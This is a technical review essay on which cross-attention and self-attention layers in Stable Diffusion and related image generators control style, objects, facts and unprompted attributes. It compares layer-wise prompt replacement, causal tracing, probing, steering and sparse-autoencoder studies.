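| Run | A receives | B receives | Style appears if C needs both | Style appears if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Van Gogh | Van Gogh | yes | yes |
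| Corrupted, A restored | Van Gogh | damaged prompt | no | yes |
| Clean, A replaced | "a painting" | Van Gogh | no | yes |

If C needs both layers, restoring A alone does not bring back the style, but replacing A removes it. A would then look unimportant in tracing and decisive in injection, although the circuit is the same. Stable Diffusion looks like this case, because restoring single cross-attention layers mostly failed to recover an attribute, while replacing the prompt in two of them removed an attribute.

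The toy circuit also explains why tracing did find some layers. Restoring C alone brings the style back, because C's stored activation already reflects clean versions of A and B. The self-attention layers and ResNet blocks that passed the tracing test are in a similar position to C.

When either of two layers is enough on its own, the weaknesses are reversed. Tracing identifies both layers, but injection misses them. Language models contain similar backup components, which take over when an experimenter disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. LocoGen could underestimate a layer's importance for the same reason, especially if the backup lies outside the window.

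Injection is not exactly comparable to noising, because it adds an instruction as well as removing one. The score for facts measures whether "Prince Charles" overrides the prompt "The British Monarch", which all the layers outside the window still receive. The layers in the window can override the rest. For style, it is hard to tell whether "A painting" removes Van Gogh because the two layers no longer supply his style or because they push towards an ordinary painting. Giving the window an empty prompt would help to separate these explanations, since the layers were needed for the style if it still vanished.

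Other differences also make the published results hard to compare directly. Tracing restored one cross-attention layer, whereas the Van Gogh test replaced two. Tracing also pasted in a stored output that the layer had computed from the features of a different picture. With injection, the layer computes a new output from the picture it is working on, so the new prompt can fit into what is already in the picture.

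Tracing also damaged the input differently, by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda report that this method is very sensitive to the amount of noise, and that with slightly less than usual, a language model can still recover the right answer. They recommend using a second real prompt instead, as LocoGen does. Comparing two prompts reveals only the components that handle the difference between them. "Snoopy" and "dog" refer to the same species but differ in the character, so the test finds layers that separate Snoopy from other dogs and misses any that handle dogs in general.

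One experiment would remove all these differences at once. It would give the Van Gogh prompt only to layers 8 and 9 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and "a painting" to the other fourteen cross-attention layers. This reverses the original test but keeps the same prompts, layers and kind of replacement. If Van Gogh's style appears, the two layers are sufficient as well as necessary. If it doesn't, other layers are also needed, and the tracing result for cross-attention was not an artefact of its method.

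### Reading a prompt and storing knowledge

Basu and colleagues write in their abstract that the located layers control visual attributes, and that knowledge of these attributes "can be mechanistically localized" to those layers. The prompt-injection test supports the first claim but cannot establish the second, which is stronger.

The experiment changes the prompt that a few layers receive but leaves all the weights unchanged. It therefore shows how the picture depends on the prompt these layers receive, but not how much of Van Gogh's look their weights contain.

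The information that the prompt concerns Van Gogh reaches a layer in the embedding $c$, and the value matrix $W^V$ converts it into a form that the image features can use. The knowledge of what his paintings look like could then be in several places:

- The text encoder may already have turned the name into a description of swirls and strong colours, which the layer only passes on.
- The matrix $W^V$ may add much of the description itself.
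- The layer may pass on little more than a label, which later ResNet blocks and self-attention layers turn into brushwork.

All three arrangements would produce the same outcome when the two layers receive "a painting". A layer can control a style without storing it.

The test's limits are clearest for facts, because the injected prompt, "Prince Charles", names the person to be drawn. A model that had never linked the British throne to anyone would pass if it could draw Prince Charles. For facts, LocoGen finds the layers where a name overrides a title, but the test does not show whether those layers also contain the link between the title and Elizabeth II.

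Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give a general account of such gaps. They sort claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, on which evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The lowest rung covers associations, where an activation occurs together with a behaviour. The second covers interventions, where changing the activation changes the behaviour. The top rung covers what would have happened in a single case under a change that nobody made.

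LocoGen's evidence is on the middle rung and is stronger than a correlation, because the method changes the layers' input. Joshi and colleagues argue that even this kind of evidence supports only limited claims. If altering activations makes a language model begin to refuse requests, the experiment shows that altering them there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect carries over to new prompts. Several explanations may fit the same interventions equally well, and the evidence then narrows the possibilities only to that group, as with the three possible locations of Van Gogh's style.

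To separate them, someone would have to vary the weights. One could fine-tune the whole of Stable Diffusion 1.5 until it no longer produced Van Gogh's style, then put the original key and value matrices back into layers 8 and 9. If the style returned, these matrices contained something missing elsewhere; if it did not, the loss was in the rest of the network. Editing the located matrices, as Basu and colleagues go on to do, is weaker evidence for storage, because an edit could also remove the style if the matrices only controlled the use of information stored elsewhere.

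### Choices that the prompt leaves open

LocoGen only concerns attributes that a prompt mentions. A prompt such as "a photo of a person" does not specify a gender, so the network has to determine how the person looks. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the self-attention layers determine such unspecified attributes.

They avoided prompt injection because an injected prompt supplies the attribute whose origin they wanted to find. They generated pictures from general prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used an external classifier to label each one, for example as a man or a woman. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the label from a layer's activations. Each probe covered one layer at one denoising step, with the activations averaged over all image positions. Training used about 3,000 samples.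 Probes on self-attention layers were clearly more accurate than probes on cross-attention layers, with accuracy peaking around the middle block.

A probe shows only an association, so Zaleska and colleagues also intervened. Each probe defines the direction in activation space that best separates "man" from "woman". During generation, they added a multiple of this direction to the layer's activations from the fifteenth step on, when the probes had become reliable. They chose the direction at random for each batch of images so that the groups would appear equally often.

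They measured the remaining bias as the distance between the desired proportions and those in the pictures (lower is better):

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

If the target is an even split, a value of 0.564 for gender means that about 90 of 100 pictures show the same gender, 0.365 means about 76, and 0.085 means 56. Image quality hardly differed between the two kinds of steering for gender and age, but for race it was somewhat worse with self-attention.

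The self-attention layers steered for gender are in the middle block and at 16 × 16 on the upward path. They are next to cross-attention layers 7 to 10, which include the two that control Van Gogh's style. The two methods thus point to different kinds of layer in the same part of the network.

This difference partly follows from how cross-attention works. All pictures made from one prompt share the same value vectors. If the prompt does not mention gender, a cross-attention layer can reflect the gender of the person being generated only through how much each image position takes from each word. The layer names in the paper suggest that the probes read the output of the attention layer itself. If so, less information about gender was available to the cross-attention probes.

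The steering result may have the same cause. Self-attention and cross-attention layers add their output to the same image features, one shortly after the other, so equally good directions should have nearly the same effect when added after either layer. The cross-attention directions came from the weaker probes, so they were probably worse. Adding the self-attention direction at the cross-attention layer would show whether it matters where a direction is added or only which direction is used.

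Neither type of attention layer was clearly better to fine-tune on pictures of the desired groups. Self-attention did better for gender (0.463 against 0.535), while cross-attention did better for age (0.681 against 0.770) and race (0.449 against 0.524). These labels are uncertain because the cross-attention figures are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for its own method, which fine-tuned the self-attention layers for gender and age, according to the appendix. The result would still be mixed if the labels were swapped.

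Zaleska and colleagues go further and argue that open choices and explicit prompts use different internal mechanisms. As evidence, they trained another set of probes to predict whether a picture of, say, a woman came from "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a woman". Guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right 62 percent of the time for men, 71 percent for women and 89 percent for younger people, but only 57 percent for sad people.

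This shows that the activations differ, which is expected when the prompts differ, but it is little evidence about the mechanism. Another of their results suggests instead that the two cases share at least part of their mechanism. Steering directions learned from explicit prompts reduced gender bias about as well as those learned from general ones (0.087 against 0.089), although the resulting images were less similar to the originals.

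Their paper also tests prompt injection itself. They gave one cross-attention layer at a time a specific prompt, such as "image of a woman", while all the others received a general one, such as "portrait of a doctor". In an example from SANA, a newer generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, injecting the prompt into a single layer changed the doctor from a man to a woman. One cross-attention layer can therefore introduce an attribute that the prompt in the others leaves open, even though restoring one layer in the tracing experiments seldom overcame the damaged prompt in the other fifteen. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they then fine-tuned the cross-attention layers that injection had ranked highest, which reduced bias slightly more than fine-tuning randomly chosen ones. The bias scores were 0.515 against 0.542 for gender, 0.699 against 0.733 for age, and 0.485 against 0.537 for race.

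The last experiment by Zaleska and colleagues is close to LocoGen's work on facts. SDXL usually draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden for "a photo of the USA president". Using probes, they identified the 20 of its 70 self-attention layers that were most informative about which president appeared, and they steered 100 pictures towards Obama.

| Layers steered in SDXL | Pictures that show Obama | Similarity to the original picture |
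|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The selected layers worked better than random ones, but random layers still succeeded half the time, so information about the person must be spread widely across layers. Twenty layers is also far more than the few that LocoGen reports.

The findings are compatible if the prompt and the starting noise determine different things about the picture. The prompt "USA president" reaches the image features through cross-attention and limits the candidates to presidents. Its embedding is the same for every picture, so it cannot determine which of the three men appears in a given one. That depends on the noise, and self-attention can spread an early hint of one face across the image. Injecting a name into a few cross-attention layers narrows the candidates to one person, so the noise then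 has little effect on who appears.

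## Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and OpenJourney

The first generation of Stable Diffusion has sixteen cross-attention layers, and two groups of researchers tested what they control by giving different layers different prompts. In 2023, Voynov and colleagues found in version 1.4 that low-resolution layers determine what a picture shows, while its colours also depend on high-resolution layers. A year later, Basu and colleagues ran LocoGen on version 1.5, and their results for objects agree with the earlier ones. But they could remove a painter's style by changing two low-resolution layers, which seems to conflict with Voynov and colleagues' conclusion that every layer contributes to style.

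### Coarse and fine layers

When Voynov and colleagues swapped the prompts that had produced the red lizard, giving "red cube" to the low-resolution layers and "green lizard" to the others, the model drew a green cube. In both runs, the object came from the low-resolution layers, which they call coarse, and the colour from the high-resolution layers, which they call fine.

The coarse group in this demonstration was smaller than that description suggests. According to the paper's supplement, it contained only layers 6, 7 and 8, numbered in the order they run. These are the last layer of the downward path, the middle block and the first layer of the upward path, and they were enough to determine whether the image showed a cube or a lizard. The other thirteen layers received the other prompt, although three of them (5, 9 and 10) also work at 16 × 16.

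Voynov and colleagues also looked for this division in the attention weights. They combined 50 objects with 20 appearance words in two word orders, such as "rustic chair" and "chair, rustic", and generated eight images from each of the 2,000 prompts. In each layer, they compared the average weights on the object and the appearance word. The 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 layers gave relatively more weight to the object, and the 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 layers gave relatively more to the appearance.

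These 16,000 images are weaker evidence than the lizard example, because an attention weight measures how much a layer uses a token but not what that token contributes. CLIP's encoding of each token also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector for "chair" in "rustic chair" may already contain some of the rustic style. A layer can therefore receive style information while attending to the object. Using both word orders balances this effect between the two words but doesn't remove it.

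A third experiment tested control directly. From lists of 13 objects, 11 colours and 7 styles, the researchers put together prompts such as "green bicycle, oil painting" and drew 64 random pairs. One group of layers received the second prompt of a pair and all other layers the first. The group started empty and grew outwards from the middle block:

| Step | Layers with the second prompt | Newly added |
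|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | |
| 1 | 7 | middle block, 8 × 8 |
| 2 | 6–7 | downward path, 16 × 16 |
| 3 | 6–8 | upward path, 16 × 16 |
| 4 | 5–8 | downward path, 16 × 16 |
| 5 | 5–9 | upward path, 16 × 16 |
| 6 | 5–10 | upward path, 16 × 16 |
| 7 | 1–16 | all ten layers at 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 |

Voynov and colleagues generated eight images for each pair and step, 4,096 in total. They used CLIP similarity to measure which of the two prompts each object, colour and style followed.

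The object followed the second prompt once the coarse layers received it. Style needed more layers, and colour needed all of them. In the paper's example, "Blue car, impressionism" gradually changes to "Red house, graffiti", and the house appears well before it turns red.

The sizes of the feature maps may explain this. In a 512 × 512 pixel image, each position in the middle block corresponds to a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, and each position in the finest layers to 8 × 8. The middle block, with 64 positions, is suited to placing a house, while the finest layers, with 4,096 positions each, can adjust small areas of colour and texture.

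The last step shows little more about the fine layers because it adds ten layers at once, four from the start of the network and six from its end. The colour change could come from any of them. The same problem weakens the conclusion that every layer contributes to style. The results show that the coarse layers are not enough for a complete change of style, but a few of these ten layers could account for the rest of the change.

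### Layers 6 to 9 in Stable Diffusion 1.5

LocoGen returned two windows for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the count starts at 1, layers 6 and 7 control both objects and facts, and layers 8 and 9 control style. If it starts at 0, both windows are one layer later, but they still contain only layers at 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 resolution.

For objects, the two studies agree closely. Layers 6 and 7 are exactly the layers that Voynov and colleagues changed in their second step. If the layers are numbered the other way, the window covers layers 7 and 8, which are also among the three that turned the cube into a lizard. The two studies used quite different prompts, however. Besides replacing Snoopy, Basu and colleagues replaced R2-D2 with "robot", Nemo with "fish" and "cat" with "dog", so their objects mostly changed into something similar.

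Facts may share a window of layers with objects because the model processes them in much the same way. To turn "President of the United States" into Joe Biden, the model has to draw a different person, which changes the picture's content, as editing an object does. The test doesn't require the model to process facts and objects differently.

Basu and colleagues chose a window of two layers for style because widening it further barely changed the CLIP-Score. They chose two layers for objects and facts in a similar way. In other models, they started their search with a window of the same proportion, one eighth of the cross-attention layers.

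At its widest, the window covered the whole upward path, including six fine layers at 32 × 32 and 64 × 64. The CLIP-Score did not keep falling as these six stopped receiving Van Gogh's name, so they seem to add little of his style once layers 8 and 9 have changed. However, the four fine layers on the downward path kept the original prompt throughout, and the CLIP-Score may miss faint traces of a style.

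### Whether the two studies conflict over style

"Style" means different things in the two studies. The seven styles in the experiment with growing groups were watercolour, oil painting, vector art, pop art, 3D rendering, impressionism and graffiti. These are media and genres, not individual artists. LocoGen replaces a painter's name with "a painting", which leaves the medium mostly unchanged. Voynov and colleagues would count a change from oil painting to vector art as a change of style, but LocoGen does not test such a change.

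This difference could explain much of the disagreement. The flat fills of vector art and the grain of a watercolour are visible in small patches, so the fine layers probably matter for them. Van Gogh's swirling skies extend over larger areas, so a layer at 16 × 16, where each position covers 32 × 32 pixels, could plausibly control them. This explanation is a guess, because neither study compared artists with media in the same experiment.

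LocoGen also sets a lower standard for control, since it only requires the original style to fade, while the growing-group experiment requires the second style to appear as well. Removing a style may take fewer layers than imposing one, for the same reason that prompt injection can find layers that causal tracing misses. If a style depends on several layers together, control in the same network would look concentrated in LocoGen's test and spread out in the growing-group experiment.

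This distinction seems to matter less for objects and facts. In the object test, the lizard had to appear in the picture, and LocoGen's score for facts rises only when the picture resembles the new person. A few coarse layers passed both tests.

Finally, the experiments change different combinations of layers. A sliding window measures the effect of two layers while the other fourteen keep the original prompt. In a growing group, each new layer adds its effect to that of the layers already changed, and the group contains both of LocoGen's style layers from step 5 onwards. If those two alone controlled media and genres, the second style should have been complete by then, and the ten fine layers should have added nothing. That did not happen, so the fine layers must matter for at least some of the seven styles.

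LocoGen could miss such a contribution if the fine layers are redundant, because a window of two leaves at least eight of the ten unchanged. The widening window makes this less likely for Van Gogh, at least on the upward path. The evidence therefore fits two narrower claims than the papers make: altering a pair of coarse layers can remove a painter's style, and a complete change of medium or genre also requires altering fine layers.

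One could check this by repeating the growing-group experiment with prompts that differ only in the artist, such as a house in the style of Van Gogh and the same house in the style of Monet. The last step would have to be split by resolution and path. If Monet's style appears by step 5, the coarse layers can impose a painter's style as well as remove one. If it appears only with the fine layers, the difference between removing and imposing a style explains more than the choice of words does.

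### OpenJourney and the role of training data

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the company PromptHero fine-tuned, or trained further, on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. LocoGen returned the same windows for OpenJourney as for Stable Diffusion 1.5: two layers starting at layer 6 for objects and facts, and two starting at layer 8 for style. The changes were also about equally visible. For OpenJourney, 137 of 165 human ratings were at least 3 out of 5, compared with 136 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

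Basu and colleagues take this to suggest that the location of control depends more on a model's architecture than on its training data. The comparison is too weak to separate the two, because OpenJourney started with Stable Diffusion 1.5's weights as well as its architecture, and those weights already reflected the original training pictures. If the original data had determined where the model handles style, moderate further training could easily have left that location unchanged.

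A better test would train the same U-Net several times from new random weights, on both the same pictures and different ones. Windows that stayed in place across all runs would support the architectural explanation, but if they moved even between runs on the same pictures, the random starting weights would partly determine their position. Stable Diffusion 2.1 comes closer to this test because it has the same layout but separately trained weights. LocoGen reports different windows for objects and facts in that model, although its text encoder is also different.

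OpenJourney shows that fine-tuning on a large set of new pictures need not move the controlling layers, so people editing a fine-tuned model may not have to repeat the search done on the base model. However, this is only one fine-tuned model, and the result may not generalise. LocoGen also reports only the best window, so fine-tuning could have made other layers more or less important without changing which window came first.

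### How later methods choose their layers

*StyleProtect* (2025), which aims to protect artists from fine-tuned models that imitate them, compares how strongly each of the sixteen cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 responds to style words and to content words. The middle layers were the most sensitive to style, above all one labelled "up1.attn2".

The label could refer to layer 10 or to the whole block from layer 8 to layer 10, because in the software names that Basu and colleagues list, "attn2" marks every cross-attention layer and "attentions.2" is the third unit of a block. All three layers work at 16 × 16 on the upward path, where LocoGen found Van Gogh's style.

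This seems to contradict the attention study by Voynov and colleagues, in which layers of this size attended more to the object. That study used appearance words such as "fluffy", "retro" and "industrial", so the choice of words may again explain the difference. Both results come from attention maps, which don't show how the picture changes when a layer's input changes.

*SAeUron* (2025) does intervene, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Switching off the features for a style or an object removes it from the picture. The method removes objects at a block called up.1.1 and styles at the next block, up.1.2. The researchers chose these blocks because they worked best in trials, and they evaluated the method on a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects.

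In Stable Diffusion 1.5's naming, these are the blocks that contain layers 9 and 10. The width of the activations supports this reading. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adopts the same two blocks and trains autoencoders with 20,480 features, sixteen times the size of their input. The input therefore has 1,280 numbers, the width Basu and colleagues give for their controlling layers.

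The blocks come slightly later than LocoGen's windows but in the same order, with objects before style. We would expect this if layers 6 and 7 bring in the object and layers 8 and 9 the style. An autoencoder works on a block's output, which includes the effects of earlier layers, so a good place to filter out a style may be just after the layers that bring it in from the prompt.

The blocks do not strictly separate style from objects. The 2026 paper uses up.1.1, the block preferred for objects, to remove a particular combination of style and object, so that block must also carry usable information about style. For removing a style or an object alone, the paper takes its choice of blocks from *SAeUron*, so it adds no independent evidence about which blocks work best.

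A different picture seems to emerge from Lin, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt*, who treat 11 of the 16 layers as the primary ones for style. Their method, ProStyle, also runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it takes the style from a reference image. A papercraft guitar, for example, can lend its layered texture to a red fox. The method compresses the reference image into 16 vectors, and each cross-attention layer $l$ adds keys and values from these vectors to those from the prompt:

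$$K_l = \bigl[K_l^{\text{text}};\ \alpha_l K_l^{\text{ref}}\bigr], \qquad V_l = \bigl[V_l^{\text{text}};\ \alpha_l V_l^{\text{ref}}\bigr].$$

The factor $\alpha_l$ is 1 in the eleven primary layers and 0.05 in the other five. The primary layers are 1 to 4 and 10 to 16, if one converts the paper's count from 0 to a count from 1. The five with the low factor are layers 5 to 9, which include all four of LocoGen's controlling layers. ProStyle therefore adds a style most weakly in the layers where LocoGen removes one. (If LocoGen's numbers start at 0, its style window is layers 9 and 10, with one layer in each group.)

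The purpose of the split explains part of this. A reference image shows objects as well as a style, and strong conditioning in the coarse layers could bring the guitar into the picture along with the papercraft. Lin and colleagues took the division of roles between layers from earlier studies and gave the low factor to the layers where a reference might interfere with the requested content. The eleven primary layers include all ten that work at 32 × 32 and 64 × 64. The count of 11 therefore reflects where a style can be added safely more than how many layers control it.

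ProStyle's ablations, which remove or alter one part of the method at a time, confirm that the coarse layers matter for style. The main measure is Style-CSD, the similarity between a picture's style and that of sample images from the same category that have no clear subject. With a factor of 0 in layers 5 to 9, ProStyle's style pathway scored 0.353. A factor of 0.05 raised the score to 0.381. A factor of 1 raised it to 0.387, but the difference between those two scores is within the variation between random seeds. With a factor of 1, the pictures also followed the requested content slightly less well.

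Surprisingly, a twentieth of the strength achieves almost the whole gain. However, the matrices that produce $K_l^{\text{ref}}$ and $V_l^{\text{ref}}$ are trained with the factor in place, so they can learn to produce larger vectors that offset part of the reduction. The factor therefore does not directly measure influence.

Another ablation tested groups within the five layers, using shorter training runs and a smaller test set. The eleven primary layers kept their full factor each time:

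| Layers with a factor of 0.05 | Style-CSD | Gain over none |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3953 | |
| 5–6 | 0.4055 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.4070 | 0.0117 |
| 8–9 | 0.3970 | 0.0017 |
| 5–7 | 0.4151 | 0.0198 |
| 7–9 | 0.3985 | 0.0032 |
| 5–9 | 0.4203 | 0.0250 |

Layers 8 and 9 contribute the least. Adding them changes the score by +0.0017 when no other layers are included, −0.0085 with layer 7 and +0.0052 with layers 5–7, which averages close to zero. Adding layers 5 and 6 raises the score in every comparison the table allows. This ranking is tentative because the differences are small and Lin and colleagues don't report how much the score varies between these short runs.

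Even if it holds, it does not refute LocoGen. Eleven other layers already supply the style at full strength, so layers 8 and 9 may have little to add. LocoGen tests whether the picture loses Van Gogh's style when these two layers no longer receive his name. They could be decisive in that test and still be unnecessary when the style comes from an image.

The ablations do not test the choice of primary group, because every variant that divides the layers keeps the same eleven at full strength. Comparing these eleven with eleven chosen at random, or giving layers 5 to 9 the full factor and the rest the low one, would show whether the choice matters.

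## Stable Diffusion 2.1

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has the same sixteen-layer layout as version 1.5, but different weights and a different text encoder. Using LocoGen, Basu and colleagues found that control over style starts at layer 8 in both models. Control over objects starts at layer 8 in version 2.1, compared with layer 6 in version 1.5, and control over facts starts at layer 7, compared with layer 6. The layout of the U-Net alone therefore does not determine which layers control an attribute.

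### How far the windows move

The paper gives two widths for the windows in version 2.1. Its main text places style at layer 8 with a window of two layers in both models. The caption of the CLIP-Score plot and the hyper-parameter appendix both give three layers for version 2.1. The table shows both readings, counting layers from 1.

| Attribute | Version 1.5, two layers | Version 2.1, two layers | Version 2.1, three layers | Layers in common with 1.5 on either reading |
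|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 8–9 | 8–9 | 8–10 | 8 and 9 |
| Objects | 6–7 | 8–9 | 8–10 | none |
| Facts | 6–7 | 7–8 | 7–9 | 7 |

The width is more likely to be three layers. The appendix gives this as the result of a search on version 2.1, whereas the main text covers both models in one sentence and may just repeat the value for 1.5. If three is right, two layers were probably not enough to pass the threshold in version 2.1. The human ratings also suggest a weaker effect in version 2.1, where 102 of 165 were at least 3 out of 5, compared with 136 for version 1.5.

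The object window moves the furthest. In version 2.1, it lies entirely on the upsampling path, and its three layers are all the cross-attention layers at the first resolution after the middle block. The two fact windows share only the middle block. Counting layers from 0 would move every window one layer later without changing the overlaps.

These distances are still small. With sixteen layers, a three-layer window can start at fourteen positions, and each attribute's window starts within two positions of where it started in version 1.5. In version 2.1, the windows for facts (layers 7–9) and objects (layers 8–10) share two of their three layers. Whether the model handles facts and objects in different places therefore depends on whether layer 7 or layer 10 matters more for each.

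These windows all come from one paper, and repeating Voynov and colleagues' lizard and cube experiment in version 2.1 would be a quick independent check. If objects in version 2.1 depend on layers 8 to 10, changing the prompt in layers 6, 7 and 8 should turn a cube into a lizard less reliably than it did in version 1.4.

### What a wider window does to the starting layer

Widening the window can move its starting layer even if the network stays the same. For example, suppose each layer has a fixed effect on facts, the effects add up, and layers 6 to 9 have effects of 4, 6, 3 and 5, while all other layers have none. The best two-layer window is then 6–7, with a total of 10. The best three-layer window is 7–9, with a total of 14, compared with 13 for 6–8. The start moves from layer 6 to layer 7, the same shift reported for facts.

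The change from two layers to three does not explain the shift for objects, as long as the layers' effects roughly add up. Layers 6–8 and 8–10 share layer 8, so LocoGen would choose 8–10 only if layers 9 and 10 together had a larger effect than layers 6 and 7. If that were also true in version 1.5, LocoGen would have chosen 9–10 there instead of 6–7. The object window therefore moved either because the two networks differ or because the scores are noisy. Running LocoGen on version 1.5 with three layers would show whether the facts also moved.

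### What else changed between the versions

Basu and colleagues suggest that the text encoder "may contribute" to the shift, since the two models have similar U-Nets and trained on similar amounts of data. The models also differ in several other ways, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* and the notes of Stability AI, the company that released version 2.1. (Hugging Face is a platform that hosts models.)

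| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION's OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Encoder output that the U-Net reads | last layer | last layer but one |
| Starting point | random weights, by way of versions 1.1 and 1.2 | new training from scratch, by way of version 2.0 |
| Training images | LAION images with English captions, later only those with high aesthetic scores | part of LAION-5B with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5 |
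| Sexually explicit images | left in | filtered out, strictly for 2.0 and less strictly for 2.1 |
| Training steps | 1.54 million | 1.62 million (512-pixel model) or 1.90 million (768-pixel model) |
| Final resolution | 512 × 512 | 512 × 512 or 768 × 768 |
| Training target | the noise | the noise (512) or a mixture called $v$ (768) |

The step counts are totals across the successive training stages. They support the claim that the amount of training was similar, but the training images could still have been very different.

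The text encoder could plausibly affect which layers control what, because it stays fixed while the U-Net learns, and all the key and value matrices adapt to its vectors. Version 1.5 uses vectors from the encoder's last layer, and version 2.1 uses those from the layer before it. In training, CLIP compares a caption with an image using only one vector from the last layer, taken at the end of the text. The last layer's outputs for other tokens, such as "Snoopy", don't affect this comparison, but the previous layer's outputs do. This difference could change how much processing the U-Net needs to draw Snoopy, and in which layers. But it doesn't explain why the layers that control objects changed between versions while those that control style did not.

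Resolution and training target are possible causes only if Basu and colleagues tested the 768-pixel model, and they do not specify which model they used. In Microsoft's catalogue entry *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the name without a suffix refers to the 768-pixel model, while the smaller model's name includes "base". This makes it somewhat more likely that they tested the 768-pixel model.

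The object window moved away from the middle block, although the higher resolution would be expected to move it closer. The 768-pixel model has larger feature maps, so each position covers a smaller share of the picture. If controlling an object requires positions that each cover a large share, control should move towards the middle block.

The training target is harder to rule out. In the notation used for the noise mixture earlier, the 768-pixel model predicts

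$$v = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\epsilon - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,x_0 ,$$

where $x_0$ is the compressed image. Any prediction of $\epsilon$ or $v$ also implies a guess at the image. If $\delta$ is the error in that guess, the two training losses are

$$L_\epsilon = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2, \qquad L_v = \frac{1}{1-\alpha_t}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The second is $1/\alpha_t$ times the first. At a very noisy step with $\alpha_t = 0.01$, the same error in the image therefore counts a hundred times as much when the model predicts $v$ as when it predicts noise. The layout and rough shapes of a picture form at these steps, so the new target could affect which layers control objects. However, the 768-pixel model switched to predicting $v$ only after 1.4 million training steps of predicting noise, and the layers' roles may already have been fixed by then.

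The training images also differ, which could matter for facts because LocoGen's prompts for facts all ask for a person. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter for version 2.0 had drastically reduced the number of people in the data. Version 2.1 is version 2.0 trained further with a looser filter, which applied to only the last 8 to 14 percent of version 2.1's training steps.

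The shift could also be due to chance. The two U-Nets started from different random weights, which may determine whether a network comes to rely on layer 6 or layer 8 for objects.

### Weaker knowledge of artists and people

Version 2 was known from the start for responding poorly to names. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 made celebrities harder to generate and no longer imitated artists such as Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whom version 1 users often named in prompts. Fortune described these changes as a response to critics. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, denied that the company had removed artists from the data. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he blamed the new encoder, because OpenAI's CLIP had learned from many pictures of celebrities and artists and LAION's had not.

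The encoder cannot be the whole reason. Stability AI claimed that version 2.1 was much better than 2.0 at art styles and pictures of people, and both versions use the same encoder. If the claim is right, the improvement came from further training on less strictly filtered images.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) measured how many training images a model needs before it can imitate a person or an artist. They collected 400 names in each of four groups, generated 1,000 pictures per name, and scored how closely the pictures resembled that name's training images. They then sorted the names by number of training images and looked for the first jump in the score.

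| Group | Images needed, version 1.5 | Images needed, version 2.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 | 45% |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 | 58% |
| Classical artists | 112 | 185 | 65% |
| Modern artists | 198 | 241 | 22% |

Verma and colleagues also attribute the difference to the text encoder. To check this, they measured the threshold for politicians in the five versions from 1.1 to 1.5, which share one encoder. It was 234 in four of them and 252 in the other. But these versions also share their original weights and much of their training data, so any of the three shared features could explain the stable threshold.

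Their counts may also exaggerate the difference, because they cover all of LAION-5B, while version 2.1 trained on a filtered part of it. A celebrity with 527 pictures in the full collection may have had far fewer in the training data, especially since the filter removed so many people. The model would then seem to need more pictures than it did.

The names in LocoGen's tests have far more training images than these thresholds require. Van Gogh, for example, has about 213,000. Version 2.1 has clearly learned to associate his name with his work, but it is unclear how strongly the name affects the picture.

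A weaker effect would make the layers harder to locate. As an invented example, suppose a picture's CLIP-Score with the Van Gogh prompt is 0.30 in version 1.5 and 0.26 in version 2.1, and falls to 0.22 in both when the style is gone. The best window can then lower the score by 0.08 in version 1.5 but only 0.04 in version 2.1. If the random variation between pictures is the same in both, the lowest score is more likely to fall on the wrong window in version 2.1. Human raters would also see less of a change, which may partly explain the lower ratings.

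One remedy is to measure each drop as a share of the largest possible one. For a window starting at layer $j$, with $s_0$ the average score of the ordinary pictures and $s_{\text{all}}$ the score when all sixteen layers receive the second prompt, that share is

$$r_j = \frac{s_0 - s_j}{s_0 - s_{\text{all}}} .$$

This puts both models on the same scale, so one threshold can set the window size fairly for both. It doesn't reduce random variation. Reducing that requires more prompts and more starting noises.

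However, weak knowledge of names doesn't explain the shift itself well. It should affect style and facts the most, because those prompts depend on the names of artists and public figures. But style kept its starting layer, and objects shifted the most, even though one of the object prompts is just "cat".

### Separating the causes

The developers released several versions along the way, and running LocoGen on them would test some of the causes without any new training.

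| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 with 2.1, both 512-pixel | filter, 220,000 further steps | encoder, resolution, target |
| 2.1 at 512 with 2.1 at 768 pixels | resolution, target, later training stages | encoder, first 1.4 million steps |
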